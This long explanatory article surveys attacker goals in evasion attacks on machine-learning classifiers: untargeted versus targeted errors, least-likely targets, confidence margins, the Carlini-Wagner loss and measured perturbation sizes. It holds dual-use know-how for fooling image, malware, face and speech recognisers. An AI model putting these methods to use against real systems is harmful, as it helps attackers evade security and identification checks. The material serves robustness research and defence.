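# Attacker goals in evasion attacks: any wrong label, a chosen label, the least likely label, and how confident the error must be

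## What an attacker can ask of a wrong answer

In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output by changing the input, not the model. For example, the attacker might swap a few words in a spam email, add inert code to a program file, or lay faint noise over a photograph. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the earliest work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a simple filter without spoiling the message for a human reader. Image classifiers became the main subject from about 2014, after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes almost invisible to people could make a deep neural network mislabel a picture.

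Some attackers succeed if the model makes any mistake. Others need it to output a particular wrong label, and some of these also need that label to score far above every other label, so that the system treats the answer as certain.

### Classifiers, budgets and access

A neural network sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, which include many breeds of dog and also fire engines. Given a photograph of a beagle, it computes 1,000 scores, one per class, called logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The class with the highest score becomes the label. If there were only three classes, with logits of 5 for beagle, 3 for basset hound and −1 for fire engine, their probabilities would be about 88, 12 and 0.2 per cent. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding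 10 to all three changes nothing, and a gap of 2 always makes one class about 7.4 times as probable as the other.

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much the attacker may change the picture. To the network, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255, and the distance between two such lists can be measured in several ways. The L0 norm counts how many numbers changed. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. Raising every number by 1 gives an L∞ distance of 1 and an L2 distance of about 388; raising a single number by 200 gives 200 on both. The choice of norm also affects what a person sees. Biggio and Roli note that attacks measured in L2 or L∞ alter all the pixels slightly,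 which looks like a faint blur if it is visible at all. Attacks measured in L1, the sum of the sizes of the changes, alter a few pixels heavily, which looks like grains of salt and pepper.

A budget limits the attacker's changes so that the correct answer stays the same. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the assumption that a small enough change does not alter what the picture shows, so a new label must be an error. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 would let an attacker turn any photograph into a plain grey rectangle, and no classifier could then do better than guess. Typical tests on photographs allow far less, for instance 8/255. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats badly. A malware writer, for example, does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still does its damage.

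What the attacker knows matters as much as how much the attacker may change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system, but may be able to submit pictures and see the scores, or only the winning label. An attacker without even that access can build the adversarial example on a different model and hope that it also fools the real one.

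An attacker with white-box access can compute gradients. For each of the 150,528 numbers in the beagle picture, the gradient shows in which direction and how fast a small change to that number would change a chosen quantity, such as the model's confidence in "beagle". A one-step attack computes the gradient once and changes every number by the full ε in the direction that helps the attacker. The standard example is the fast gradient sign method. An iterative attack, such as projected gradient descent, takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each, and brings the picture back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. The attacker's goal determines which quantity to use. Carlini and colleagues observe that many untargeted attacks work by lowering confidence in the correct label, here "beagle", while targeted attacks work by raising confidence in another label, such as "fire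 engine".

### Four goals and the choice of a target

Classifications of attacker goals usually start from a list of four in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). The mildest is confidence reduction, where the model still labels an image "beagle" but with a probability of perhaps 45 per cent instead of 88. On many systems this would be a failed attack, but it is useful where doubtful cases get separate treatment. The email filter SpamBayes, studied in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), has two thresholds on its spam score and three verdicts: spam, legitimate and unsure. A spammer whose message is rated "unsure" has at least kept it out of the spam folder. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases,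 researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers relied on cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. The attackers presumably wanted these pages to be classified as legitimate, but the detector sent them to the analysts.

Misclassification, the second goal, is what most later papers call an untargeted attack. The attacker accepts any label except the original one. "Original" can mean either the true label or the label the model gave before the attack, and these differ when the model was already wrong. In that case, an attacker who needs only a label other than the true one has succeeded without doing anything. Carlini and colleagues point out that papers differ on whether the model must first have classified the unmodified picture correctly.

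The remaining two goals both fix the wrong label in advance, but they differ in what the attacker starts from. In targeted misclassification, the attacker may submit any input. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a set of speckles that a network classifies as a digit, and they cite Nguyen and colleagues, who produced images that look like noise to people but that a network confidently labelled as a television. In source/target misclassification, the attacker starts from a given picture and must get the chosen label without visibly changing it. In the best-known case, Szegedy and colleagues altered a photograph of a vehicle so slightly that people could not see the change, and the network labelled it "ostrich".

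Most of the four goals can be ranked by difficulty, but the third, targeted misclassification, does not fit neatly into the ranking. For a fixed beagle picture, an attacker who gets the label "fire engine" has also caused a misclassification, and if the model began with more than 50 per cent confidence in "beagle", that confidence must have dropped too. Targeted misclassification does not require the attacker to start from a beagle, and a free choice of input can make the job easier. Later work mostly drops the distinction between targeted and source-target attacks. Carlini and colleagues treat the two terms as names for the same attack, and "targeted attack" now normally means altering a real input so that the model gives it a label chosen beforehand.

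The experimenter must still choose which wrong label to target. The beagle has 999 of them, and some are much harder to reach than others. The simplest rule is to draw a target uniformly at random from the 999, which measures the average case. An experimenter can instead report the easiest target, meaning the class that needs the smallest perturbation, or the hardest, which needs the largest. Finding either one directly means running 999 attacks on every picture and comparing them. Another rule takes less computation. It targets the least-likely class, the one to which the model gives the lowest probability on the unmodified picture, and one pass through the network is enough to find it. This class is an imperfect stand-in for the hardest target, because a low initial probability does not prove that the class needs a large perturbation. For the beagle, the easiest target is probably another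 hound, and the least-likely class may well be something like a fire engine.

In principle, the untargeted goal and the easiest target require the same smallest change. The smallest change that produces any wrong label must produce a particular one, so it is also the smallest of the 999 targeted changes. Biggio and Roli base their untargeted attack on this idea, driving the input towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest.

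None of these goals includes a required level of confidence in the wrong label. Confidence reduction concerns only the model's confidence in the right label. An attacker who wants the model to predict "fire engine" with 99 per cent confidence rather than 34 must specify that separately, usually as a minimum gap between the highest logit and the second highest.

### Two meanings of "targeted"

Some older papers in this field use "targeted" in a different sense. Huang and colleagues restated a taxonomy that some of them had introduced in 2006, when the main concerns were spam filters and intrusion detectors. One of its axes, specificity, runs from "targeted" to "indiscriminate" and describes which inputs the attacker wants the system to get wrong. A targeted attack aims at a single message or a small set of them, while an indiscriminate attack aims at anything in a broad class, such as "any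 false negative". In one of their experiments on SpamBayes, the attacker wants the filter to throw out one specific legitimate email and plants messages in its training data to make it do so. This is a poisoning attack, which corrupts training, rather than an evasion attack, but the taxonomy covers both.

The old and new senses of "targeted" are independent. If an attacker wants a camera to misidentify one particular person and doesn't care whose name comes up instead, the attack is targeted in the old sense but untargeted in the new. A sticker that caused any road sign it was placed on to be read as a speed limit would be untargeted in the old sense but targeted in the new.

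Biggio and Roli reserve "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for the choice of inputs and call the choice of label "error specificity". An attack is error-specific if it needs one particular wrong class and error-generic if any wrong class will do. They explain in a footnote that they did not follow Papernot and colleagues in using "targeted" for the choice of label because this would cause confusion. They were right, and their terms are clearer, but "targeted" is now commonly used for the choice of label in evasion attacks.

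The NIST taxonomy uses "targeted" in two senses, so the reader has to go by the type of attack. In its discussion of white-box evasion, an attack is targeted if "the adversarial example's class is selected by the attacker" and untargeted if the examples are "misclassified to any other incorrect class". Its glossary, however, uses the older sense, defining a targeted poisoning attack as one that changes the prediction on "a small number of targeted samples". The taxonomy's general definition of evasion also refers to changing a classification to "an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice", which, taken literally, would exclude the untargeted attacks it later describes.

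### Where the goal makes a practical difference

With two classes, an attacker has no choice of wrong label. A malicious program can only be misclassified as "benign", so an untargeted attack on it is also a targeted one. This may explain why the older taxonomy had no word for the choice of label, because researchers who worked on spam and malware had little need of one. Biggio and Roli's error-generic and error-specific attacks come from a formulation that extended an earlier two-class attack to many classes.

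With two classes, the direction of the error matters. Carlini and colleagues remark that defenders of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. This is usually right, but an attacker sometimes wants the opposite error. Huang and colleagues separate integrity attacks, which let harmful items through, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable. In their example, an unscrupulous business owner wants a competitor's spam filter to mark legitimate orders from customers as spam.

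When a model has 1,000 classes, the untargeted goal can become almost trivial. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs for such tests, has classes for more than a hundred breeds of dog. An untargeted attack that changes "beagle" to "basset hound" counts as a success, just as if it had changed the label to "fire engine", though few people would have a use for the first error and many would make it themselves. A high untargeted success rate on such a model is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could make it output anything useful, which is the main reason researchers set targets.

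Some attackers need a particular answer. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition systems. A wearer who wants to avoid recognition needs any outcome except their own name, while one who wants to pass as someone else, for instance to get through a door, needs one name out of all those enrolled. The difference is greater in speech recognition, where an arbitrary wrong transcription is likely to be gibberish. Vassilev and colleagues cite a targeted attack by Carlini and Wagner that produces a recording very similar to an existing one but transcribed by the system as any text the attacker chooses. Against a digital assistant that acts on commands, only the targeted attack is of much use.

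An attacker who alters a traffic sign would accept many wrong labels, but not every one. Papernot and colleagues use the example of a slightly altered stop sign that a driverless car misreads and so fails to stop. Most wrong labels would have that effect, but a car that reads "give way" will still slow down. Carlini and colleagues doubt that the example describes a likely crime, because few people have a financial motive to make cars crash. The stop sign's popularity in the literature is not evidence that anyone attacks stop signs.

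For people who build and test a model, untargeted attacks can matter more than targeted ones. One reason Carlini and colleagues give for studying adversarial examples is to find out how badly a system could behave in the worst case. A tester doing this wants to know about every error within the budget, including confusions between similar dog breeds. A model that resists all untargeted attacks within a given budget also resists all targeted ones, but a model that has resisted only attacks with random targets may still mistake an input for a similar class.

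## The geometry of attack goals and confidence margins

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and an evasion attack moves an input a short distance out of the correct label's region. An untargeted attack can end in any wrong region, while a targeted attack must end in a particular one, so resistance to untargeted attacks implies resistance to targeted ones. If the attacker also wants the classifier to be confident in its error, the input must move some distance past the border into a wrong region.

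### Two ways to state each goal

Let x be the original picture, x′ the altered one, and y the correct label, which the model gives to x. Z_i(x) is the logit of class i, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the pictures in the norm the attacker uses.

A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change to the input that produces a required outcome. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, state the targeted version, which they take from Szegedy and colleagues. The attacker minimises the distance d(x, x′), subject to the model labelling x′ as t and every pixel staying within its permitted range. In the untargeted version, the label only has to differ from y.

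A maximum-confidence attack fixes the budget instead and makes the error as confident as the budget allows. This form comes from *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013 and dealt with detectors of malicious PDF files. Such a detector computes one score, g(x), and rejects the file if the score is positive. The attacker minimises g(x) within a maximum distance of the original file. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that a score barely below zero would be enough, but argue against aiming for one because the defender could block the attack by moving the threshold slightly.

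Biggio and Roli use differences between class scores, because with more than two classes there is no single score to lower. With logits as the scores, their formulas give the last column of this table.

| Goal | Minimum distance: find the nearest x′ for which | Maximum confidence: within d(x, x′) ≤ ε, maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | the label is not y | (max over i ≠ y of Z_i) − Z_y |
| Targeted at class t | the label is t | Z_t − (max over i ≠ t of Z_i) |
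| Random target | the label is t, with t drawn uniformly from the wrong labels | the targeted formula for that t |
| Least-likely class | the label is t, where t has the lowest logit on x | the targeted formula for that t |
| Hardest target | the label is t, where t is the wrong class whose nearest x′ is farthest away | the targeted formula for the t whose best attainable margin is lowest |
| Targeted with margin κ | Z_t exceeds every other logit by at least κ | the targeted formula; the attack succeeds if the result reaches κ |

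The targeted formula is the margin itself. The untargeted formula is weaker because it measures only how far the correct label falls below the highest wrong label. If an attack drives the logit of the correct label, "beagle", to 0 and those of "basset hound" and "bloodhound" to 6, the untargeted formula gives 6, but the two hounds are tied and each gets at most about half the probability. An attacker who will accept any wrong label but wants a confident error has to maximise the largest targeted margin among the wrong labels.

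*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), gives another version, in which the untargeted attacker minimises the probability of the correct class. This usually causes an error, but it is not the same as aiming for one. A classifier with three classes still predicts the correct class if it gives that class 40 per cent and the others 30 per cent each, but it makes an error if it gives the correct class 45 per cent and another class 55 per cent.

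For a given picture and target, minimum-distance and maximum-confidence attacks trade distance against margin along the same curve. A minimum-distance attacker fixes the margin, possibly at zero, and finds the smallest distance that achieves it, while a maximum-confidence attacker fixes the distance and finds the largest margin within reach. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) describes the two aims as substantially different, and they do produce different pictures. The minimum-distance picture sits on the border of the wrong region, while the maximum-confidence picture usually uses the whole distance budget to get as deep into that region as it can.

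### Any wrong region, or one in particular

Let R_t be the set of inputs that the model labels t. An untargeted attack succeeds in the "basset hound" region, in the "fire engine" region or in any of the other wrong ones, so its success region is the union of them all. The distance from a point to a union of sets is the smallest of the distances to the separate sets. Hence

untargeted distance = the minimum, over all t ≠ y, of the distance to R_t.

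This holds for any classifier and any norm. The average perturbation over random targets is at least as large, and the hardest target requires the largest. In a footnote, Carlini and Wagner accordingly describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of attacking every target and keeping the closest result.

Each target region is the intersection of the regions where the target class outscores each other class. For an input to be labeled "fire engine", that class must outscore "beagle", "basset hound" and each of the other 997 classes. Meeting all 999 conditions requires a perturbation at least as large as the largest that any single condition requires. It can require a larger one, because the nearest point that satisfies one condition may violate another.

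An untargeted attack avoids this difficulty because it succeeds as soon as any class overtakes "beagle", even if a third class has overtaken both. The distance to the nearest error can therefore be found by comparing each wrong class with the correct one separately and taking the smallest distance. For a targeted attack, the same pairwise comparison gives only a lower bound on the distance.

When the logits are linear functions of the input, the pairwise L2 distance is the gap Z_y − Z_i divided by the length of that gap's gradient. DeepFool, an untargeted attack that Carlini and Wagner describe, treats the network as if it were linear, steps towards the solution of that simpler problem, and repeats until the label changes.

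The least-likely class is only a stand-in for the hardest target, because the distance to a class depends on the slope in this formula as well as the logit gap. A class that trails the correct class by 5 logits overtakes it after half a unit of distance if the gap closes at 10 logits per unit, while a class that trails by only 3 needs one and a half units if its gap closes at 2 per unit.

### Four logits worked through

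A small example shows how much the class in between can matter. Suppose the input is the logit vector itself, so the attacker changes the scores directly. The model has four classes, with beagle at 5, basset hound at 4, fox at 2 and fire engine at 0. Beagle is the correct class, and the distance is L2.

For "basset hound" the gap is 1. The shortest move that closes it lowers beagle and raises basset hound by half a point each, so that they meet at 4.5. That move has length √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. It ends in a tie on the border, and any further move in the same direction changes the label.

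For "fox", the pairwise formula gives a distance of 3/√2 = 2.12, with beagle and fox meeting at 3.5. Basset hound is still at 4, so the model predicts "basset hound", which is enough for an untargeted attack but not for this one. All three classes have to reach a common level, and the distance is smallest when that level is their average, (5 + 4 + 2)/3 = 3.67. The scores then move by 1.33, 0.33 and 1.67, for a distance of √4.67 = 2.16.

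For "fire engine", the least likely class, the pairwise formula gives a distance of 5/√2 = 3.54, with beagle and fire engine meeting at 2.5. Basset hound, at 4, is again above that point, so it has to come down too. The average of 5, 4 and 0 is 3, so beagle comes down by 2, basset hound comes down by 1, and fire engine goes up by 3. The distance is √(4 + 1 + 9) = √14 = 3.74. Fox, at 2, is already below 3 and can stay there.

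In this model, reaching the least likely class takes a perturbation 5.3 times as large as an untargeted attack needs. A random target takes a perturbation of 2.20 on average, which is 3.1 times the untargeted size. Both ratios follow from the four numbers at the start, so they are not evidence about real networks.

The distances also depend on the norm. Under L∞, the attacker can move every logit by the full amount, so lowering the "basset hound" logit adds nothing to the distance. The three distances become 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, half the gaps. Under L0, with no limit on how far a logit may move, raising one logit is enough to reach any target, so "fire engine" is at the same distance as "basset hound".

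### What a margin means

All these attacks end in a tie or just past one. For an attacker who wants confidence, the quantity to control is the margin, the target's logit minus the highest of the others. Its meaning follows from the softmax function, which divides every class's exponential by the same sum. In the ratio between the target and the runner-up, class r, that sum cancels:

p_t / p_r = e^(Z_t) / e^(Z_r) = e^(Z_t − Z_r) = e^m.

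A margin of m makes the target e^m times as probable as the runner-up. That is about 2.7 times for a margin of 1, 148 times for a margin of 5 and 22,000 times for a margin of 10.

These are odds against one rival, not the target's probability, which also depends on the number and scores of the other classes. With a margin of 2, the target's probability is 88 per cent if there are two classes, but could be as low as 0.7 per cent if there are 1,000 and the other 999 all score exactly 2 below it. To guarantee at least 99 per cent however the other classes score, an attacker needs a margin of 4.6 with two classes and 11.5 with 1,000.

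### The Carlini-Wagner loss

The condition "the label is t" is awkward for gradient methods, because it is either true or false and gives no direction in which to move. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a quantity that falls steadily as the target gains on its rivals. Their L2 attack minimises

d(x, x′)² + c · max( (max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′)) − Z_t(x′), −κ ).

The inner maximum is the highest score among the classes other than the target, so at each step the attack pushes down the class with that score. In the example above, it would first push down beagle and later basset hound as well. Subtracting Z_t from this maximum gives the target's deficit, which is positive while another class scores higher, zero at a tie, and minus the margin once the target scores highest.

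The loss falls as the target's lead grows, until the lead reaches κ and the deficit is −κ. Beyond that point the outer maximum keeps the loss constant, so only the distance term still has an effect, and it pulls the picture back towards the original. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, note that without this floor the loss would keep falling as the target's lead grew, which a minimum-distance attacker does not want. They call the results low-confidence adversarial examples when κ is 0 and high-confidence ones as κ grows.

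The constant c weighs the deficit against the distance. In the basset hound example, let s be the amount by which beagle falls and basset hound rises. With κ = 0, the attack minimises 2s² + c · max(1 − 2s, 0). If c is below 1, the minimum lies at s = c/2, short of the border, and the attack fails. If c is 1 or more, the minimum lies exactly at s = 0.5, the true nearest point, however large c is. Without the floor, a c above 1 would move the minimum to s = c/2, farther past the border than κ = 0 requires. With κ = 2, the attack needs c to be at least 3.

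On a real network, a large c makes the attack worse because the first steps then optimize for the label and not the distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. They also use logits rather than probabilities in their loss, because a suitable c is roughly the inverse of the loss's gradient. Gradients of probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude during the optimization, so no single c suits all of it.

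Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, drew the path of such attacks on an ImageNet classifier, with κ = 1 and "harvestman", an arachnid, as the target. In their figure, the region of sufficient confidence lies inside the "harvestman" region, set back from all its borders. The attack enters the outer region, continues until it reaches the inner one, and then only reduces the perturbation.

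In the four-logit model with κ = 2, an attacker targeting "basset hound" has to turn a deficit of 1 into a lead of 2. The shortest move that makes this change of 3 has length 3/√2 = 2.12 and ends with beagle at 3.5 and basset hound at 5.5. For "fire engine", the attacker has to lower beagle and basset hound to a common level and raise fire engine to 2 above it. The level that minimizes the distance is (5 + 4 − 2)/3 = 2.33. The three logits then move by 2.67, 1.67 and 4.33, for a total distance of √28.67 = 5.35.

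| Target | Pairwise formula, κ = 0 | True distance, κ = 0 | True distance, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basset hound | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Fox | 2.12 | 2.16 | 3.74 |
| Fire engine (least likely) | 3.54 | 3.74 | 5.35 |

The confidence margin adds between 1.4 and 1.6 to the distance to every target. This triples the distance to the basset hound, the easiest target, but adds only 43 per cent to the distance to the fire engine, the least likely one, so the ratio between the two falls from 5.3 to 2.5. If an attacker already needs a confident error, also requiring a particular label increases the distance by a smaller factor, at least in a model as regular as this one.

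A maximum-confidence attacker on the same model would seek the largest margin attainable within a fixed perturbation budget. With an L2 budget of 3, that margin is 3.24 logits for "basset hound", which makes the label about 26 times as probable as the runner-up. For "fox" it is 1.07, or about 3 times as probable. The attacker cannot make the model predict "fire engine" within this budget, because its logit stays at least 0.93 below the highest.

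### Equal κ in unequal models

The size of a network's logits is partly an accident of training. Multiplying all of them by 100 leaves every label and region unchanged, so an attack with κ = 0 has to move just as far as before, but every margin becomes 100 times larger. If the four-logit model's logits were 500, 400, 200 and 0 for the same input, κ = 2 would require a margin of only 0.02 on the old scale. The distance to the basset hound target would then be 0.72 instead of 2.12.

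Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed, does almost exactly this. The defender trains a network with a modified softmax that divides all logits by a constant, the temperature, before it computes probabilities. The network learns larger logits to compensate, and they stay large when the defender sets the temperature back to 1 for use. Carlini and Wagner measured this in 2016 with a temperature of 100. The L1 norm of a picture's logits (the sum of their absolute values) averaged 482 for the distilled network (standard deviation 457) and 5.8 for the ordinary one (standard deviation 6.4).

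The difference between two logits cannot exceed the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of all the logits. For the ordinary network, κ = 20 is more than three times the largest margin possible on an image with an average L1 norm. For the distilled network, 20 is about 4 per cent of the average norm. To make the distilled network as confident in a wrong label, relative to the size of its logits, as the ordinary network is at κ = 20, an attacker would need a κ of roughly 1,660. This conversion is rough because the L1 norm does not measure margin. For example, adding 10 to every logit would raise the norm without changing any margin.

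The formula e^m still holds in both networks, so at κ = 20 each assigns the target about 485 million times the probability of the runner-up. But at the temperature of 100 used to train the distilled network, the same 20 logits would give odds of only 1.2 to 1. Both the nominal probability and κ are poor guides to how unusual an error is for a given model. Comparing the margin with the model's margins on unmodified pictures is more informative, though papers that report κ often omit this comparison.

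### Theorems about the distance to another class

The union and intersection argument ranks the goals but does not show how far apart the regions are. Some researchers have looked for bounds that hold for every classifier.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove a bound for untargeted attacks. They assume that pictures come from a generator, a function that turns a list of normally distributed random numbers (the latent vector) into an image, and that the generator is smooth, so that a small change to the list makes only a limited change to the picture. If a latent step of length 1 moves the picture by at most 1, and all classes are equally common, then a step of that length can change the label for at least 68 per cent of pictures when there are 2 classes, 89 per cent when there are 10 and 98 per cent when there are 1,000. This step is fairly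 small, since a typical latent vector of 100 numbers has a length of about 10. Fawzi and colleagues note that under an earlier bound, more classes had made an attack harder.

Adding classes strengthens the guarantee that an attacker can reach some wrong label, but weakens the guarantee for a chosen one. The proof uses an inequality about how quickly a region must grow when one adds everything within a given distance of it. Applied to a single target class, the inequality guarantees that a move of length 1 can reach that class from at least 68 per cent of the other pictures when there are 2 classes, 32 per cent when there are 10, and 1.7 per cent when there are 1,000. With two classes the goals are the same, because there is only one wrong label. These percentages are lower bounds, so a real network may be easier to attack.

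*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) extends a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues to targeted attacks. The theorem treats a picture as a point in a cube, with each coordinate between 0 and 1. It assumes that no class's pictures are packed too densely anywhere in the cube, and that the model gives the correct label to less than half of the cube's volume. If the cube has many dimensions, almost every point then lies close to a border between labels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the argument to target regions of any size, under conditions on the number of classes and the volume of each region. They conclude that, as the number of dimensions grows, the extra change to the picture needed to produce a chosen label, rather than any wrong one, becomes negligible.

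If inputs are spread evenly over the cube, all but a thousandth of them lie within an L2 distance of 1.23 of any set that fills half the cube, and within 2.47 of any set that fills a thousandth of it. These distances don't depend on the number of dimensions, so a larger picture spreads the same total change over more pixels. In a 64 by 64 colour picture, the two distances correspond to typical changes of 2.8 and 5.7 grey levels out of 255, compared with 0.8 and 1.6 at 224 by 224. The targeted distance is still twice the untargeted one, but the difference shrinks from almost three grey levels to less than one.

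Photographs, however, are far from evenly spread over the cube, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues show. For each class, they drew the tightest box they could around the pictures, aligned with the directions in which the pictures vary, and measured its volume. The volume shrank exponentially with the number of dimensions, at a rate that rose with resolution, from 0.80 per dimension at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96 for photographs of vegetable seeds. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives a meaningful bound only if the mean squared change to the picture, times π, exceeds this rate. The changes that fooled the networks in Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' experiments were typically between a millionth and a ten-thousandth, too small by a factor of at least 2,500. The volumes are estimates, because each class had too few photographs and the researchers had to add flipped, rotated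 and cropped copies, but the errors would have to be enormous for the bound to apply. The extra change needed for a targeted attack did shrink with resolution in their experiments. The theorem as it stands cannot explain this, and they leave open whether the cause lies in geometry and the data or in the design of the networks.

The condition on volume looks doubtful too. Most of the cube consists of images that look like television static, and a network need not classify a thousandth of the cube's volume as "fire engine". The guarantee weakens as the target region gets smaller.

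Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) had already objected to such arguments in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*. Real pictures of a class may occupy only a tiny part of the region the network gives that label. If they sit in the middle of it, the attacker isn't helped by most of the region lying near a border. Their own theorem uses L0 distance, the number of inputs changed, instead of volume. Under this theorem, changing roughly m inputs should be enough to reach any chosen class in a network with m classes.

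In this argument, the attacker takes a picture x and any other picture that already has the wanted label, and alters x until the network gives it exactly the same scores as the other picture. A network built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, is piecewise linear. Within one piece, changing about m inputs is enough to set m scores. When the altered picture crosses into the next piece, the equations change, and the attacker solves them again by changing the same inputs. L0 counts each of those inputs once, no matter how often or how far it moves. In L2 the moves would add up and the argument would fail, as Shamir and colleagues acknowledge.

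They tested the idea on a network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Different changes to the same 11 pixels were enough to turn high confidence in the original digit into high confidence in any of the other nine. Because the method copies the whole list of scores, a larger margin doesn't require changing more inputs, as was the case under L0 in the four-logit model. However, the theory allows an input to take any value with unlimited precision, whereas a pixel has to stay between 0 and 255. The result shows that reaching a chosen label need not involve many pixels, but not that the altered picture would pass unnoticed or even be a valid picture.

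None of these theorems gives the distance from a real photograph to a chosen class in L2 or L∞. That distance has to come from experiments, which have their own difficulty.

### Whether the search finds the nearest point

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the target region, because gradient methods search downhill from their starting point and can get stuck in a local minimum. For the same reason, a failed attack does not prove that the region is out of reach. Carlini and Wagner reduce this risk by starting the search from several random points near the original image.

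Biggio and colleagues also found that when they only lowered the detector's score, the search sometimes ended in a flat region far from any file in the training data. The score means little there and may never cross the threshold. They added a term that draws the search towards regions where legitimate files are common. This raised the chance of evasion, but it could require more changes to the file for the same score.

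Even the choice of c affects the distance an attack finds. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5 per cent of the shortest from any c they tried in 70 per cent of cases, and within 30 per cent in 98 per cent of cases. The true minimum remained unknown.

The union argument offers a partial check on an attack's search. The true untargeted distance cannot exceed the true distance to any target, so if an untargeted attack needs a larger change than a targeted attack on the same picture, its search has missed a nearer point. DeepFool missed nearer points in the 2016 experiments, where its changes were larger on average than those found by Carlini and Wagner's attack on the easiest target. The check is inconclusive when the targeted attack needs the larger change, because either the target region is farther away or the targeted search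 stopped too early.

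## What each goal costs an attacker who can see the model

An attacker with white-box access and a good attack can make an undefended network output almost any label. The goals therefore differ less in success rate than in how much of the image has to change. Experiments from 2015 to 2020 measured that change. They also show that a poor attack can easily make a chosen label look harder to get than it is.

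### Distances on three datasets

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner attacked image classifiers on three datasets. They trained their own networks for MNIST (grey handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). These networks were right on 99.5 and 80 per cent of test pictures respectively. For ImageNet they used Inception v3, which Google had already trained. With κ set to 0, they attacked 1,000 pictures from each dataset and reached the target label every time, at the mean distances below. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and L0 counts the pixels changed.

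| Pictures and norm | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| MNIST, L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 3.9 |
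| CIFAR-10, L0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet, L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 108 |

Carlini and Wagner label the outer columns "untargeted" and "least likely", but they state that they did not consider untargeted attacks and that, on ImageNet, they approximated the easiest and hardest targets by trying 100 random classes. The first figure in each ImageNet row is therefore probably for the easiest of those 100 targets and the last for the hardest, which need not be the class with the lowest probability. If so, the true range is wider than the table shows, because a random sample of 100 has only about a one in ten chance of including the easiest of the 999 wrong classes.

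Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, ran the same L2 attack against Inception v3 on 100 pictures, with only nine random target classes. The hardest target needed an L2 distortion of 0.97 and the easiest 0.51, a ratio of 1.9 instead of 6.9. A figure for the "hardest target" means little unless you know how many targets were tried.

The CIFAR-10 ratio is also somewhat too high because the network mislabels a fifth of the test pictures before any attack. The easiest target needs no change on those pictures, which lowers its mean. Chen and colleagues used only pictures that the network had labelled correctly and got 0.21, 0.39 and 0.55, a ratio of 2.6. For MNIST, where hardly any pictures start out mislabelled, their ratio was again 1.9.

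The gap between goals is widest in L0. In the four-logit model, every target was equally near under that norm because a single score could move without limit. But a pixel cannot go past black or white, so an attacker who needs a larger effect has to change more pixels. Part of the gap may come from the search. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts with every pixel free to change and freezes the least useful ones step by step until the L2 attack inside it fails. The set that remains is not always the smallest possible. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of the same pattern with their own attack, which favours changing few pixels. On ImageNet, their hardest target took 5.4 times the L1 change of the easiest but only 2.3 times the L2 change.

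For photographs, all these changes are tiny. An L2 distance of 2.22, spread evenly over a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, changes each value by about 1.1 grey levels out of 255, and a distance of 0.32 changes it by about 0.16. On MNIST, which has far fewer pixels, the easiest target requires a change of 12 levels and the hardest 24. The goals therefore differ most, in relative terms, on photographs, where a person is least likely to notice any of the changes.

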